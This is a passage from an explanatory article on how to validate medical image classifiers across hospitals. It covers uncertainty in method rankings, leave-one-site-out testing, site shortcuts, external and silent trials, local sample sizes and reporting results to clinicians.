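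Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This depends on how often the two methods are right about the same images. Suppose one model is 80% accurate, the other is 79% accurate, and both are right on the same 67% of images. The first model alone is then right on 13% and the second alone on 12%, which is 65 and 60 images in a test set of 500. A lead of five images could easily be luck. By their formula, the probability that the second model is at least as good is about 33%.

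Of the 43 classification papers that reported enough information for the calculation, 86% had a probability above 5%, and 58% had a probability above 30%. The highest possible value is 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. The papers rarely reported how often two methods were both right, so the researchers used a typical value of 67% from 12 other imaging tasks. The conclusion held when they used higher and lower values.

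Showing a gain of 0.01 in accuracy would take at least 4,000 images, eight times the median test set. In the example above, the probability would still be about 10% with 4,000 images, and lowering it to 5% would take about 6,800. Comparing two models that rarely disagree would take fewer images. The smallest hospital in the stomach-tissue study has 198 slides, so a gain of 0.01 there means two more slides classified correctly.

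An earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found a similar problem in segmentation. The group reconstructed confidence intervals for 77 papers from the same meeting. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between the two best methods. Overlap with such an interval does not prove that two methods are equally good, because both are tested on the same images and tend to do badly on the same ones. The 2025 study accounts for this, so it is better evidence about claims that one method outperforms another.

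### An older warning from brain imaging

Researchers in brain imaging met these problems earlier because their datasets were so small. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected sample sizes from 642 studies and found a median of 89. From experiments and simulations, he estimated how far a cross-validated accuracy typically lies from the true one:

| Sample size | Likely error in accuracy |
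|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

About one result in ten would fall outside these limits. If the cases were independent and the classifier were fixed, the error for 100 cases would still be about ±7 points. Varoquaux attributes the rest of the error to variation in training and to correlations between cases. Intervals based on the spread of scores across folds were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been.

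When accuracy estimates have large errors, trying many methods and keeping the best can also make a classifier look better than it is. Varoquaux showed this with scans of a person looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other scanning session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%, and then ran almost 50 standard analyses. Their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one reached 71% with only four. A researcher who reported only that analysis would have appeared to have a working classifier. Such selection may help explain why the published brain-imaging studies with small samples tended to report higher accuracies than those with large ones.

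Repeating random splits is a partial remedy. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that it reduces the noise in a performance estimate more than researchers had expected. In experiments on tissue images and written reviews, 20 splits could give an estimate as precise as one from a single test set about 11 times larger. Retraining a model on one fixed split helps less, because the same test cases remain easy or hard each time.

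Like the fixed split, a leave-one-site-out test uses the same test patients every time, because the test set already includes every patient from the withheld hospital. Extra random seeds therefore cannot reduce the error that comes from testing those particular patients.

### Seventeen sites, most of them small

*Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia, 2026) describes a classifier that uses brain scans to distinguish people with autism from people without it. The data came from 871 people at 17 sites, with between 11 and 172 people per site. Accuracy averaged 82.0% across withheld sites, ranging from 63.6% to 95.5%. The table gives Wilson intervals for six of the sites.

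| Withheld site | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 52% to 95% |
| OHSU | 18 of 25 | 72.0% | 52% to 86% |
| Stanford | 23 of 25 | 92.0% | 75% to 98% |
| KKI | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |
| Trinity | 42 of 44 | 95.5% | 85% to 99% |
| NYU | 158 of 172 | 91.9% | 87% to 95% |

The classifier's accuracy differs by 20 percentage points between OHSU and Stanford, but that is a difference of only five people. If the classifier were equally accurate at both, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 14% of the time.

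However, chance does not explain the whole range. If every site had the same true accuracy, a spread at least this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. The 17 accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and removing the expected sampling error leaves real differences with a standard deviation of roughly 5 or 6 points. Accuracy therefore differs between sites, but for most individual sites there is not enough data to tell whether the classifier does better or worse than average.

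Rahman and colleagues suggest that limited sample sizes and differences between sites explain the weaker results at KKI, OHSU and a third small site. A small test set makes a score less certain but does not systematically lower it. The two smallest sites had accuracies of 82% and 87%, and Stanford, with 25 people, had one of the highest.

Accuracy fell slightly at new sites, from 84.4% in random ten-fold cross-validation to 83.2% at withheld sites if each person counts equally, which is the fairer comparison. Varoquaux cites two earlier multi-site studies, one on autism, in which prediction also worked about as well across sites as within them, though both studies had many sites to train on.

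### A hospital with only one class

Some hospitals contribute only healthy patients, or only diseased ones. AUC is calculated from pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so it is undefined for these hospitals. Entering 0.5 or 1 instead would be arbitrary, and leaving a hospital out without saying so would hide the fact that the results don't cover every hospital.

Researchers can still report the measures that need only one class. If a hospital supplies 60 healthy patients and the classifier correctly calls 54 of them negative, its specificity there is 90%, with a confidence interval from 80% to 95%. This is useful evidence about false alarms at a new hospital if the threshold came from the other hospitals. It doesn't show how many diseased patients the classifier would miss. Researchers can also check whether the predicted risks are too high on average.

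If a hospital has only one diseased patient, its AUC is the share of its healthy patients who score lower than that patient. With 59 healthy patients and a true AUC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.24. Researchers should therefore decide, before seeing the results, how many patients a hospital needs in each class for its AUC to be reported.

### Balancing folds without splitting hospitals

Another option is to group hospitals so that every fold contains both classes. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, developed a way to do this for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Their method assigns each hospital to exactly one fold and searches for the assignment with the smallest error:

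error = Σ (patients of class *f* in fold *c* − total patients of class *f* ÷ *k*)²

The sum runs over every class and fold, and *k* is the number of folds. Suppose six hospitals have 60 diseased and 120 healthy patients between them. With three folds, the target is 20 diseased and 40 healthy patients per fold.

| Fold | Hospitals (diseased / healthy) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (20 / 10) and B (0 / 30) | 20 / 40 |
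| 2 | C (15 / 25) and D (5 / 15) | 20 / 40 |
| 3 | E (12 / 28) and F (8 / 12) | 20 / 40 |

This grouping has an error of zero. Pairing A with C and B with D instead would give an error of 500 and leave one fold with only five diseased patients. Hospital B has no AUC of its own, but its patients now contribute to the pooled AUC of fold 1, which also depends on comparisons between patients from A and patients from B.

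Howard and colleagues used the method to measure how far mixing hospitals had inflated results on six types of cancer. A network could recognise the hospital a slide came from with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer, and standard methods for evening out the colour of the stains did not prevent this. They then trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, first with random folds and then with each hospital kept whole. These are some of the AUCs:

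| Feature | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Keeping each hospital's cases together, in either the training or the test set, lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average across the 58 features. When hospitals were mixed across the two sets, 56 features appeared predictable. Keeping hospitals whole lowered the AUC for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer predicted significantly better than chance. The AUC changed little or not at all for features with a clear visible basis, such as tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer.

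A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain most of this drop. Both designs used three folds, and for 32 of the 58 features the method balanced the classes exactly as well as ordinary random folds did. However, Howard and colleagues note that several of the mutations were rare, so chance could have changed the AUCs for those mutations considerably.

### A disease from one hospital only

If one hospital supplied every diseased patient, no way of grouping hospitals into training and test sets can show whether a classifier generalises. Suppose hospital A contributes 100 patients with a disease, and B and C each contribute 100 healthy patients. The labels "has the disease" and "comes from A" are then identical for every patient, so a network that recognises A's scanner fits the data as well as one that recognises the disease.

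| Split | What happens |
|---|---|
| Random folds | a network that recognises A can reach an AUC of 1 |
| Withhold A | the training data contain no diseased patients |
| Withhold B | the network trains on A and C, and the test measures only specificity |
| Withhold C | the network trains on A and B, and the test measures only specificity |

The last two tests can be particularly misleading. A network that has learned to call images from A diseased may correctly call every test patient at B healthy, because B's images do not look like A's. Its specificity would be 100%, yet it might miss every diseased patient who came to B.

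The only solution is to collect data from healthy patients at A or diseased patients at other hospitals. Healthy patients from A would show whether the network can separate the two groups when the hospital is the same, and diseased patients from B would show whether it can find the disease elsewhere. Until then, researchers could test the network on other diseases for which several hospitals supplied cases, but they would have no valid estimate for this one.

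The same problem can arise in a milder form when a feature is linked to the disease at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues warn that keeping each hospital's cases together can then hide a real biological association, because a network cannot learn it while that hospital is withheld. A large drop in AUC therefore shows that the result did not transfer, but it does not prove that the network relied on a shortcut.

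### A hospital that supplies most of the data

When one hospital contributes far more cases than the rest, withholding it removes much of the training data. In the bowel-cancer slides that Howard and colleagues used, one organisation supplied most of the patients whose status was known for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature. Withholding the fold that contained this organisation therefore left less than a quarter of these patients for training. Performance did not fall significantly, which fits other evidence that the feature produces visible changes in the tissue.

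The stomach-tissue study has a similar imbalance. Withholding hospital A leaves 2,400 slides for training and tuning, while withholding hospital E leaves 4,838. Hospital A also had the lowest AUC, 0.79. This could be because A's slides look different, its cases are harder, or the model had only half as much data to learn from.

A simple check is to repeat the other rounds with smaller training sets. When withholding E, for example, researchers could draw 2,400 slides at random from the other four hospitals, keeping the proportion of malignant slides the same. They would do this several times, since one draw might be unusual. If the AUC at E hardly changes, a lack of data is less likely to explain the low AUC at A.

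To separate the explanations at A itself, researchers need some models that have trained on its patients. They can divide A's patients into five folds and test every model on the same withheld fold, so that about 2,100 of A's slides are available for training each time. The AUCs in this example are hypothetical:

| Training data | AUC on A's test patients |
|---|---|
| 2,100 slides from B, C, D and E | 0.79 |
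| 2,100 slides from all five hospitals | 0.83 |
| 4,500 slides from all five hospitals | 0.86 |
| 2,100 slides from A alone | 0.85 |

The first two models train on the same number of slides, so the difference of 0.04 reflects the first model's lack of training on slides from A. The second and third train on the same mix of hospitals, so the further 0.03 comes from having more data. The model trained only at A shows how well a network can do on that hospital's slides after training on others from the same hospital. If its AUC were also about 0.79, the low score would more likely be due to difficult cases or unreliable labels at A.

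All the training sets of 2,100 slides should contain the same number of malignant ones, because having few malignant slides can limit a model as much as having few slides overall. The comparison is still imperfect because slides from four hospitals are more varied than slides from one, which may help a model in ways unrelated to familiarity.

A model trained at the withheld hospital is also a useful comparison only if that hospital is large. In Echle and colleagues' study of bowel tumours, Düsseldorf had only 196 patients, and training there gave worse results than training on the other cohorts. Cutting the other training set to the same size would leave each model with fewer than 200 patients, and both might then perform too poorly to show much about the difference between hospitals.

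## When is a separate external or prospective test needed?

A leave-one-site-out test does not test the final model. Before a hospital relies on that model, somebody has to test it on outside data and then on the hospital's own patients.

### Rotating hospitals or keeping one untouched

A team with five hospitals can withhold each in turn, or develop the classifier on four and keep the fifth for a single final test. Withholding each in turn uses all the data and shows how much performance varies between hospitals. A result from the fifth hospital alone does not show whether that hospital is typical.

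A classifier's test results can differ even between two outside hospitals. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* reports that a classifier for skin-cancer slides had a sensitivity of 99% on internal test slides, 88% in Helsinki and 81% at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Specificity was 92% in Helsinki and 99% at Radboud. Helsinki supplied only 80 slides, so chance may explain part of the difference. But a team that tested only in Helsinki would not have seen that the classifier can miss almost a fifth of the slides with cancer.

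Testing at an outside hospital can also overstate a classifier's performance. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of work on eye tumours, mentions a model whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. A small hospital may provide little evidence. In *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features*, a regression model had AUCs between 0.673 and 0.772 across four withheld hospitals. One of them had only 54 usable cases, seven with the disease, so an AUC of 0.72 there would have a standard error of about 0.11.

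The main reason to test at a hospital whose data played no part in development is to evaluate the model people will use. Leave-one-site-out evaluation cannot reveal a mistake in the final training run, the final threshold or the software that delivers the scores. Testing at a new hospital also avoids the tuning that occurs when a team reruns leave-one-site-out evaluation after seeing its results. This protection lasts for only one test, so a team that revises the classifier after a poor result needs another new hospital.

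When a team has data from only a few hospitals, it makes sense to hold out each one in turn during development and look for an outside hospital to test on afterwards. The outside test is more urgent if the team has repeated the leave-one-site-out evaluation many times, or if the intended users have scanners or patients that the dataset lacks.

### Fourteen validations of one model

de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, measured how misleading a single external test can be. Their model is a clinical regression model and does not read images. It predicts whether a patient will die or be severely disabled after bleeding from a burst aneurysm in the brain. It uses the patient's age, blood-pressure history and condition on arrival, the aneurysm's size and location, and a grading of the blood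 visible on a CT scan.

De Winkel and colleagues used data on 11,931 patients from 14 clinical trials and hospital registries. They withheld each study in turn, refitted the model on the other 13, and treated each result as if it were the only external validation. The mean c-statistic, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.78), but individual results ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. *I*² was 92%, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

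| Withheld study | Patients | c-statistic (95% interval) | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | What a reader of this result alone might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMASH | 327 | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.59) | +0.42 | 0.10 | the model is useless |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) | −0.02 | 0.96 | it ranks patients poorly, but its risks are accurate |
| Utrecht | 433 | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.83) | −1.03 | 0.89 | it ranks patients fairly well, but its risks are far too high |
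| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.86) | +0.47 | 1.31 | it ranks patients very well, but its risks are too low |

The calibration intercept compares average predicted and observed risk on the logit scale, and its ideal value is 0. In Utrecht, the odds of a poor outcome were about a third of what the model predicted.

Six of the 14 c-statistics were more than 0.05 away from the mean, so someone who read only one validation, chosen at random, would have had a 43% chance of being misled by at least that much. A large study would not have helped, because ISAT and SHOP both have narrow confidence intervals, one entirely above 0.74 and the other entirely below it.

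ISAT's result was probably low because the trial excluded about 90% of the patients it screened, and those who remained mostly had a good prognosis, which makes them hard to rank. Case mix does not seem to explain IMASH's low result, although de Winkel and colleagues attribute both results to it. For each study, they calculated the c-statistic to expect from its patients if the model's predicted risks were correct. This was 0.70 in ISAT, close to the observed 0.68, but 0.78 in IMASH, where the observed value was 0.52. IMASH may have recorded the predictors or the outcome differently, or the predictors may have had different effects there.

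The studies probably differ from one another more than hospitals in a typical imaging dataset do. They came from a repository spanning four continents and 30 years, and some measured outcomes at different times or did not record every predictor. The range of 0.52 to 0.84 is therefore a poor guide to how much an image classifier's AUC would vary, though the AUCs in *Cyst-X* varied about as much across its seven centres.

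de Winkel and colleagues prefer rotation to a single external validation. They accept that it needs a large dataset from many sources, and that developers usually run it themselves, so it lacks the independence of an outside test. Where no such dataset exists, they suggest several smaller external validations, each covering a different kind of change, such as a new country or period.

### How often do imaging studies use outside data?

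*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) published between January 2018 and March 2026 included external validation. Another 166 used only internal validation, and the remaining seven had no reported validation method.

The 40 also include many weak tests. Most of them used one public collection for training and another for testing, such as two editions of BraTS, an annual brain-tumour competition. Editions of the same competition can share patients and preparation methods, so the test data may differ little from the training data. Brak and colleagues found that tests on independent clinical data from several institutions were rare.

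Researchers use "external" for other designs too. *Cyst-X* applies it to leave-one-centre-out results, although no centre was kept untouched to test its final model. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, a review of models for knee-replacement patients, found three studies with external validation, one of which tested its model on patients from a different period.

Data from a different hospital can also differ less from the training data than a reader might expect. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) uses a standard public test of bowel-tissue images in which the test images come from a different clinical site. The providers had already adjusted the colours of all the images to a common standard, which removes part of the difference a model would meet at a real hospital. The paper warns that this makes the test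 weaker than the term "external validation" usually implies. A reader therefore needs to know which of the patients, hospital, scanner, period and image processing were new to the model.

### A study with both kinds of test

In *Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation to choose a network and images from a separate hospital to test it. The network classifies hand X-rays as rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis, gout or normal. They compared four networks on 1,001 X-rays from 431 people at three hospitals in Sichuan, China, using five random folds that kept each person's images together. They then retrained the best network on all 1,001 images and tested it once, without adjustment, on 178 images from 89 people at a fourth hospital.

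Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 74.7% at the fourth hospital. Even if the images from each person, two on average, carry no more information than one, the 95% interval for the lower figure is about 65% to 83%, so chance does not explain the drop. The AUC, averaged over the four categories, was still 0.917 there, so the network could rank images fairly well, but its final diagnoses were much less reliable. It recognised 94% of the images with rheumatoid arthritis in cross-validation but only 63% (29 of 46) at the fourth hospital.

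The folds mixed patients from all three development hospitals instead of holding out each hospital in turn. Holding out each hospital would have given three more results at hospitals the model had not trained on, and might have warned the team of the drop before it opened the fourth hospital's data. It would also have helped to show whether the fourth hospital was unusual. Helland and colleagues came closer to combining both kinds of test in their brain-tumour work, since they held out groups of whole hospitals in turn and kept Amsterdam as a separate test.

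The external test may also have missed a shortcut based on age. Healthy people in the development data averaged 35 years old, and those with osteoarthritis averaged 70. At the fourth hospital, the averages were 38 and 67. A network that partly recognised the bones of an older hand would therefore have scored better at all four hospitals. Deng and colleagues mention that age may have affected their results, but they had no age-matched comparison to check this.

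### What archived images cannot show

Leave-one-site-out evaluation and external validation both usually use archived images. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement procedures change over time as well as between places. A good result applies to the period when the hospitals took the images, and conditions may have changed by the time anyone uses the classifier.

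The proportion of patients with the outcome can change quickly. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes chest X-ray models that researchers ran in the background at a hospital in May and June 2020. Of 375 examinations, 10.1% came from patients who deteriorated within four days, compared with 20.3% in the archived test set. At the lower rate, a smaller share of positive results would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

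Researchers also tend to remove poor images from an archive. Deng and colleagues excluded 35 people because of artefacts or non-standard positioning. Rahman and Bagci used dental X-rays that had been screened to remove blurred images and overlapping teeth. In routine use, a classifier has to handle such images or reject them, and rejections affect its real performance. If a tool detects 90% of the cancers in the images it accepts but rejects the images of 10% of the women with cancer, it detects only 81% of all cancers.

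Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, recommend testing on the full range of images and reporting which ones the tool rejects. They tested a commercial mammography tool on 26,000 women from two English screening centres, excluding everyone whose images the vendor had already received. This is about as thorough as a retrospective test gets, but 93% of the women had images from one manufacturer's machines.

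Their study also shows that a retrospective test can establish little about clinicians' decisions. Two people normally read each mammogram in the English programme, and disagreements go to a further review called arbitration. Cushnan and colleagues set the tool's threshold so that it recalled as many women as the second human reader did. The tool still disagreed with the first reader more often than the second reader had. It missed some cancers that the humans had caught, and flagged some that doctors diagnosed only later. Replacing a reader with the tool would therefore send more women to arbitration, which takes much longer than an ordinary reading. The archive could not show whether the arbitrators would have accepted the tool's extra findings.

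### Should every hospital run its own test?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and these may not resemble the places that will use the model. Some models also depend on how a hospital works. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the different patients and care.

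The argument from hospital routines applies less to image classifiers because their input is the image itself, though an image can reveal the department or the machine. The stronger reason to test image classifiers locally is that no outside dataset fully covers the variation in scanners, settings and patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European imaging specialists, also advises hospitals to test tools on data that reflect their own imaging protocols and patients, even if the tools already have the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union.

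However, local tests are a poor replacement for external validation. A hospital needs evidence from elsewhere to choose which classifier to try. If every hospital ran only its own test, the first to try a classifier that fails almost everywhere would have no warning. Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on local data, but this produces a new model, which needs a further test on patients whose data were not used for tuning.

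A separate test is hardest for small hospitals, which have few cases and may have no one to connect the software, collect the diagnoses and analyse the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a narrative review, summarises seven accounts of hospitals installing such software. Installation took 6.3 months on average, and incompatible image archives were a common obstacle. These findings come from a handful of sites and may not apply to simpler products. Small hospitals could share the work by testing together if they use the same scanner models and settings and also analyse each hospital's results separately.

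### Silent trials

A hospital can test a classifier on current patients without risk to them by hiding its output from the clinicians. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect care. The classifier runs on each new image, and researchers later compare its scores with the diagnoses.

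Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a classifier that failed completely in a prospective test. They had built it at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict, from ultrasound images, which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When they ran it silently from August to December 2020, it classified every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50.

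The new patients were younger and more often had an obstruction on the right side, so the team first added age and side to the model. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUC to 0.84 without age and side, and 0.85 with them.

| Test of the image-only model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
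|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, file format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The team needed a second silent trial because it had used the first to repair the classifier. Specificity in the second trial was still lower than in the original test, so the classifier would have raised more false alarms than the developers first expected. Leave-one-site-out evaluation across several hospitals would probably not have revealed the file problem if all of them had supplied archived JPEGs.

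Smaller drops also occur outside imaging. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models that predict laboratory results generally had AUCs several percentage points lower in a silent trial than in retrospective testing. Some information in the research database was not available when the models had to make a prediction.

There is still no agreed way to run a silent trial. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance, and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

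### How many local cases does a check need?

The number depends on what the hospital wants to find out. *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* gives a useful example. Its researchers expected a sensitivity of 90% and wanted the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 80%. They calculated that they needed 137 patients with the disease, and another 137 without it to show the same for specificity. A standard formula gives the same answer:

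*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the lowest acceptable value, 0.80, and *p*₁ is the expected value, 0.90. The 1.28 gives the study a 90% chance of succeeding if the true sensitivity is 90%. With 62 diseased patients, the lower limit of the interval would be 80% if the observed sensitivity were exactly 90%, but about half of such studies would fall short by chance. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, on judging the depth of stomach cancers, uses this less demanding kind of calculation and arrives at 68 cases for an expected sensitivity of 85% and a lower limit of 75%.

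The hard part is finding patients who have the disease. The table shows how long a hospital with 2,000 suitable examinations a year, each from a different patient, would take to find 137 of them.

| Patients with the disease | Examinations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 685 | 4 months |
| 5% | 2,740 | 16 months |
| 2% | 6,850 | 3.4 years |
| 0.2% | 68,500 | 34 years |

The third row is close to the situation in breast screening. In Cushnan and colleagues' data, 526 of the 26,000 women (2.0%) had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. A hospital starting today would also have to wait 39 months to learn which of its apparently healthy patients had cancer. The last row matches the assumption in *Machine learning for determining lateral flow device results*, which planned for 50,000 photographs of covid-19 tests to obtain 100 positive ones.

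Hospitals can save time by taking diseased cases from their archives. They can estimate sensitivity from these cases, but the cases may come from an older scanner. The proportion of positive results that are correct will also not match routine use unless the hospitals adjust for the true frequency of the disease.

A much smaller check can still catch a serious fault. The Toronto classifier had an expected specificity of 69%, so it should have misclassified about 31% of unobstructed kidneys. At that rate, the chance of misclassifying ten unrelated infants with unobstructed kidneys in a row would be 0.31¹⁰, or less than one in 100,000. A small hospital can therefore test a few dozen recent cases to check whether the installation works, and rely on larger studies for the exact sensitivity. It should repeat the check after a new scanner, a software update or a new version of the classifier.

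### Testing the effect on clinicians

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the classifier, because they never see its output. They might ignore correct warnings, accept wrong ones or order more tests. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact. Measuring that impact requires comparing care with and without the tool, ideally with random assignment.

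Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 such trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found positive results for the main outcome in 81%. That figure may be too favourable if researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials, and we can infer little from it about the many tools that have not had a trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found links to registered prospective trials for only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, and evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

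Some fields have not reached prospective testing. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis* (Romeo, Baxevanidis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of CT scans after head injury, all of them retrospective. For MRI in Alzheimer's disease, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends a silent trial followed by a comparison of clinicians working with and without the classifier. The comparison would measure changes in clinicians' decisions, the time they take, extra tests they order and errors that affect patients.

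## How should the results be reported to clinicians?

A clinician deciding whether to use a classifier wants to know how it would perform on their own patients and scanner, which an average AUC across withheld hospitals does not show. They need to know how many diseased patients the classifier would find, how many healthy ones it would flag, and whether any of the tested hospitals resembled theirs. They also need some idea of how much the results could differ at a hospital outside the test.

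### Results as numbers of patients

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients at two hospitals that differ in how common the disease is.

| Of 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 170 of 200 | 17 of 20 |
| Diseased patients missed | 30 | 3 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false alarms) | 160 of 800 | 196 of 980 |
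| Positive results that are correct | 170 of 330 (52%) | 17 of 213 (8%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 30 of 670 (4.5%) | 3 of 787 (0.4%) |

Counts like these, called natural frequencies, make it harder to misread a sensitivity of 85% as an 85% chance that a positive result is correct. About half of the positive results are correct at the first hospital, but only about one in 12 at the second.

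A table of expected results should use the prevalence in the clinics where people will use the classifier, which may differ greatly from that in the test data. If developers expect to supply several kinds of clinic, they can give a column for each. They should also say that the calculation assumes the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. A screening clinic may see milder disease than a referral hospital, and the classifier could then miss more cases than the table shows.

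Natural frequencies can also show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the prediction interval for a new hospital runs from 65% to 95% for sensitivity and from 60% to 90% for specificity. At 2% prevalence, the classifier would find between 13 and 19 of the 20 diseased patients in every 1,000 and raise between 98 and 392 false alarms. The lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity need not occur together, since a shift in scores that lowers one usually raises the other. But for a department that has to follow up every positive result, the extra work might vary fourfold.

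### A table with every hospital

In the table below, the number of correct diagnoses at each hospital comes from Baygin and colleagues' three-centre example. The other details are hypothetical and show what a full report would contain. Each result is followed by its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | university hospital, referred patients | district hospital, outpatients | district hospital, emergency department |
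| Scanner | model X | model X | model Z |
| Same scanner model in the training data? | yes | yes | no |
| Patients tested (diseased) | 200 (100) | 200 (100) | 200 (100) |
| Patients excluded for poor images | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Reference standard | biopsy or one year of follow-up | biopsy or one year of follow-up | biopsy or one year of follow-up |
| AUC | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) |
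| Sensitivity at the preset threshold | 90% (83% to 94%) | 84% (76% to 90%) | 36% (27% to 46%) |
| Specificity at the preset threshold | 88% (80% to 93%) | 76% (67% to 83%) | 86% (78% to 91%) |
| Average predicted risk (50% had the disease) | 49% | 54% | 31% |

Most of the errors at Hospital 3 were missed disease, which the accuracy of 61% does not show. The average predicted risk was far too low, so the preset threshold did not suit this hospital. The AUC also fell, so a lower threshold would find more of the diseased patients but also cause many more false alarms.

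Readers will look for the hospital most like their own, but its result may not be the most relevant to them. The model that missed most disease at hospital 3 had never trained on images from that hospital's scanner, scanner Z, whereas the final model has. The result therefore doesn't show that the final model will miss most disease at other hospitals with scanner Z, where its performance is unknown. It is a more direct warning to hospitals whose scanner is missing from the final training data.

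The table should include the reference standard because it determines what "correct" means. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, point out that if clinicians supply the diagnoses by reading the same images as the classifier, the test measures agreement with those clinicians rather than accuracy in identifying the disease. They describe a dental review in which the assessment of the reference standard was unclear for eight of 17 studies, largely because the papers left out how the experts had reached their diagnoses or whether they had seen the algorithm's output.

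### A plot with the forecast for the next hospital

A plot shows how much results differ between hospitals and how precise each result is. This one shows the AUCs from the pancreatic-cyst study for the network trained on T2 scans in one place. The number after each hospital is its count of high-risk patients.

```
                          0.2       0.4       0.6       0.8       1.0
                          |---------|---------|---------|---------|
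Allegheny (4)                               ----------------o-----
New York University (24)                             -----o---
Mayo Clinic Florida (63)                            ----o----
Istanbul (14)                             ----------o-------
Erasmus (15)                            --------o------
Northwestern (16)                      -------o------
Mayo Clinic Arizona (16)     ------------o-------------

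Average                                       ======o=====
Next centre                         <=========================>
```

The last two bars are the confidence interval and the prediction interval calculated earlier. Plots often show only the confidence interval, which a reader could easily mistake for a forecast for their own hospital. Labelling the prediction interval "next centre" makes it clear to readers who don't know statistics. With only three hospitals, the prediction interval would cover almost the whole scale, so authors could instead write that three hospitals are too few for a forecast.

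### A misleading summary and an accurate one

Most clinicians will read a sentence or two about a classifier rather than the full table. For the three hospitals above, that summary might be "validated across three hospitals, accuracy 77%", which is misleading in several ways.

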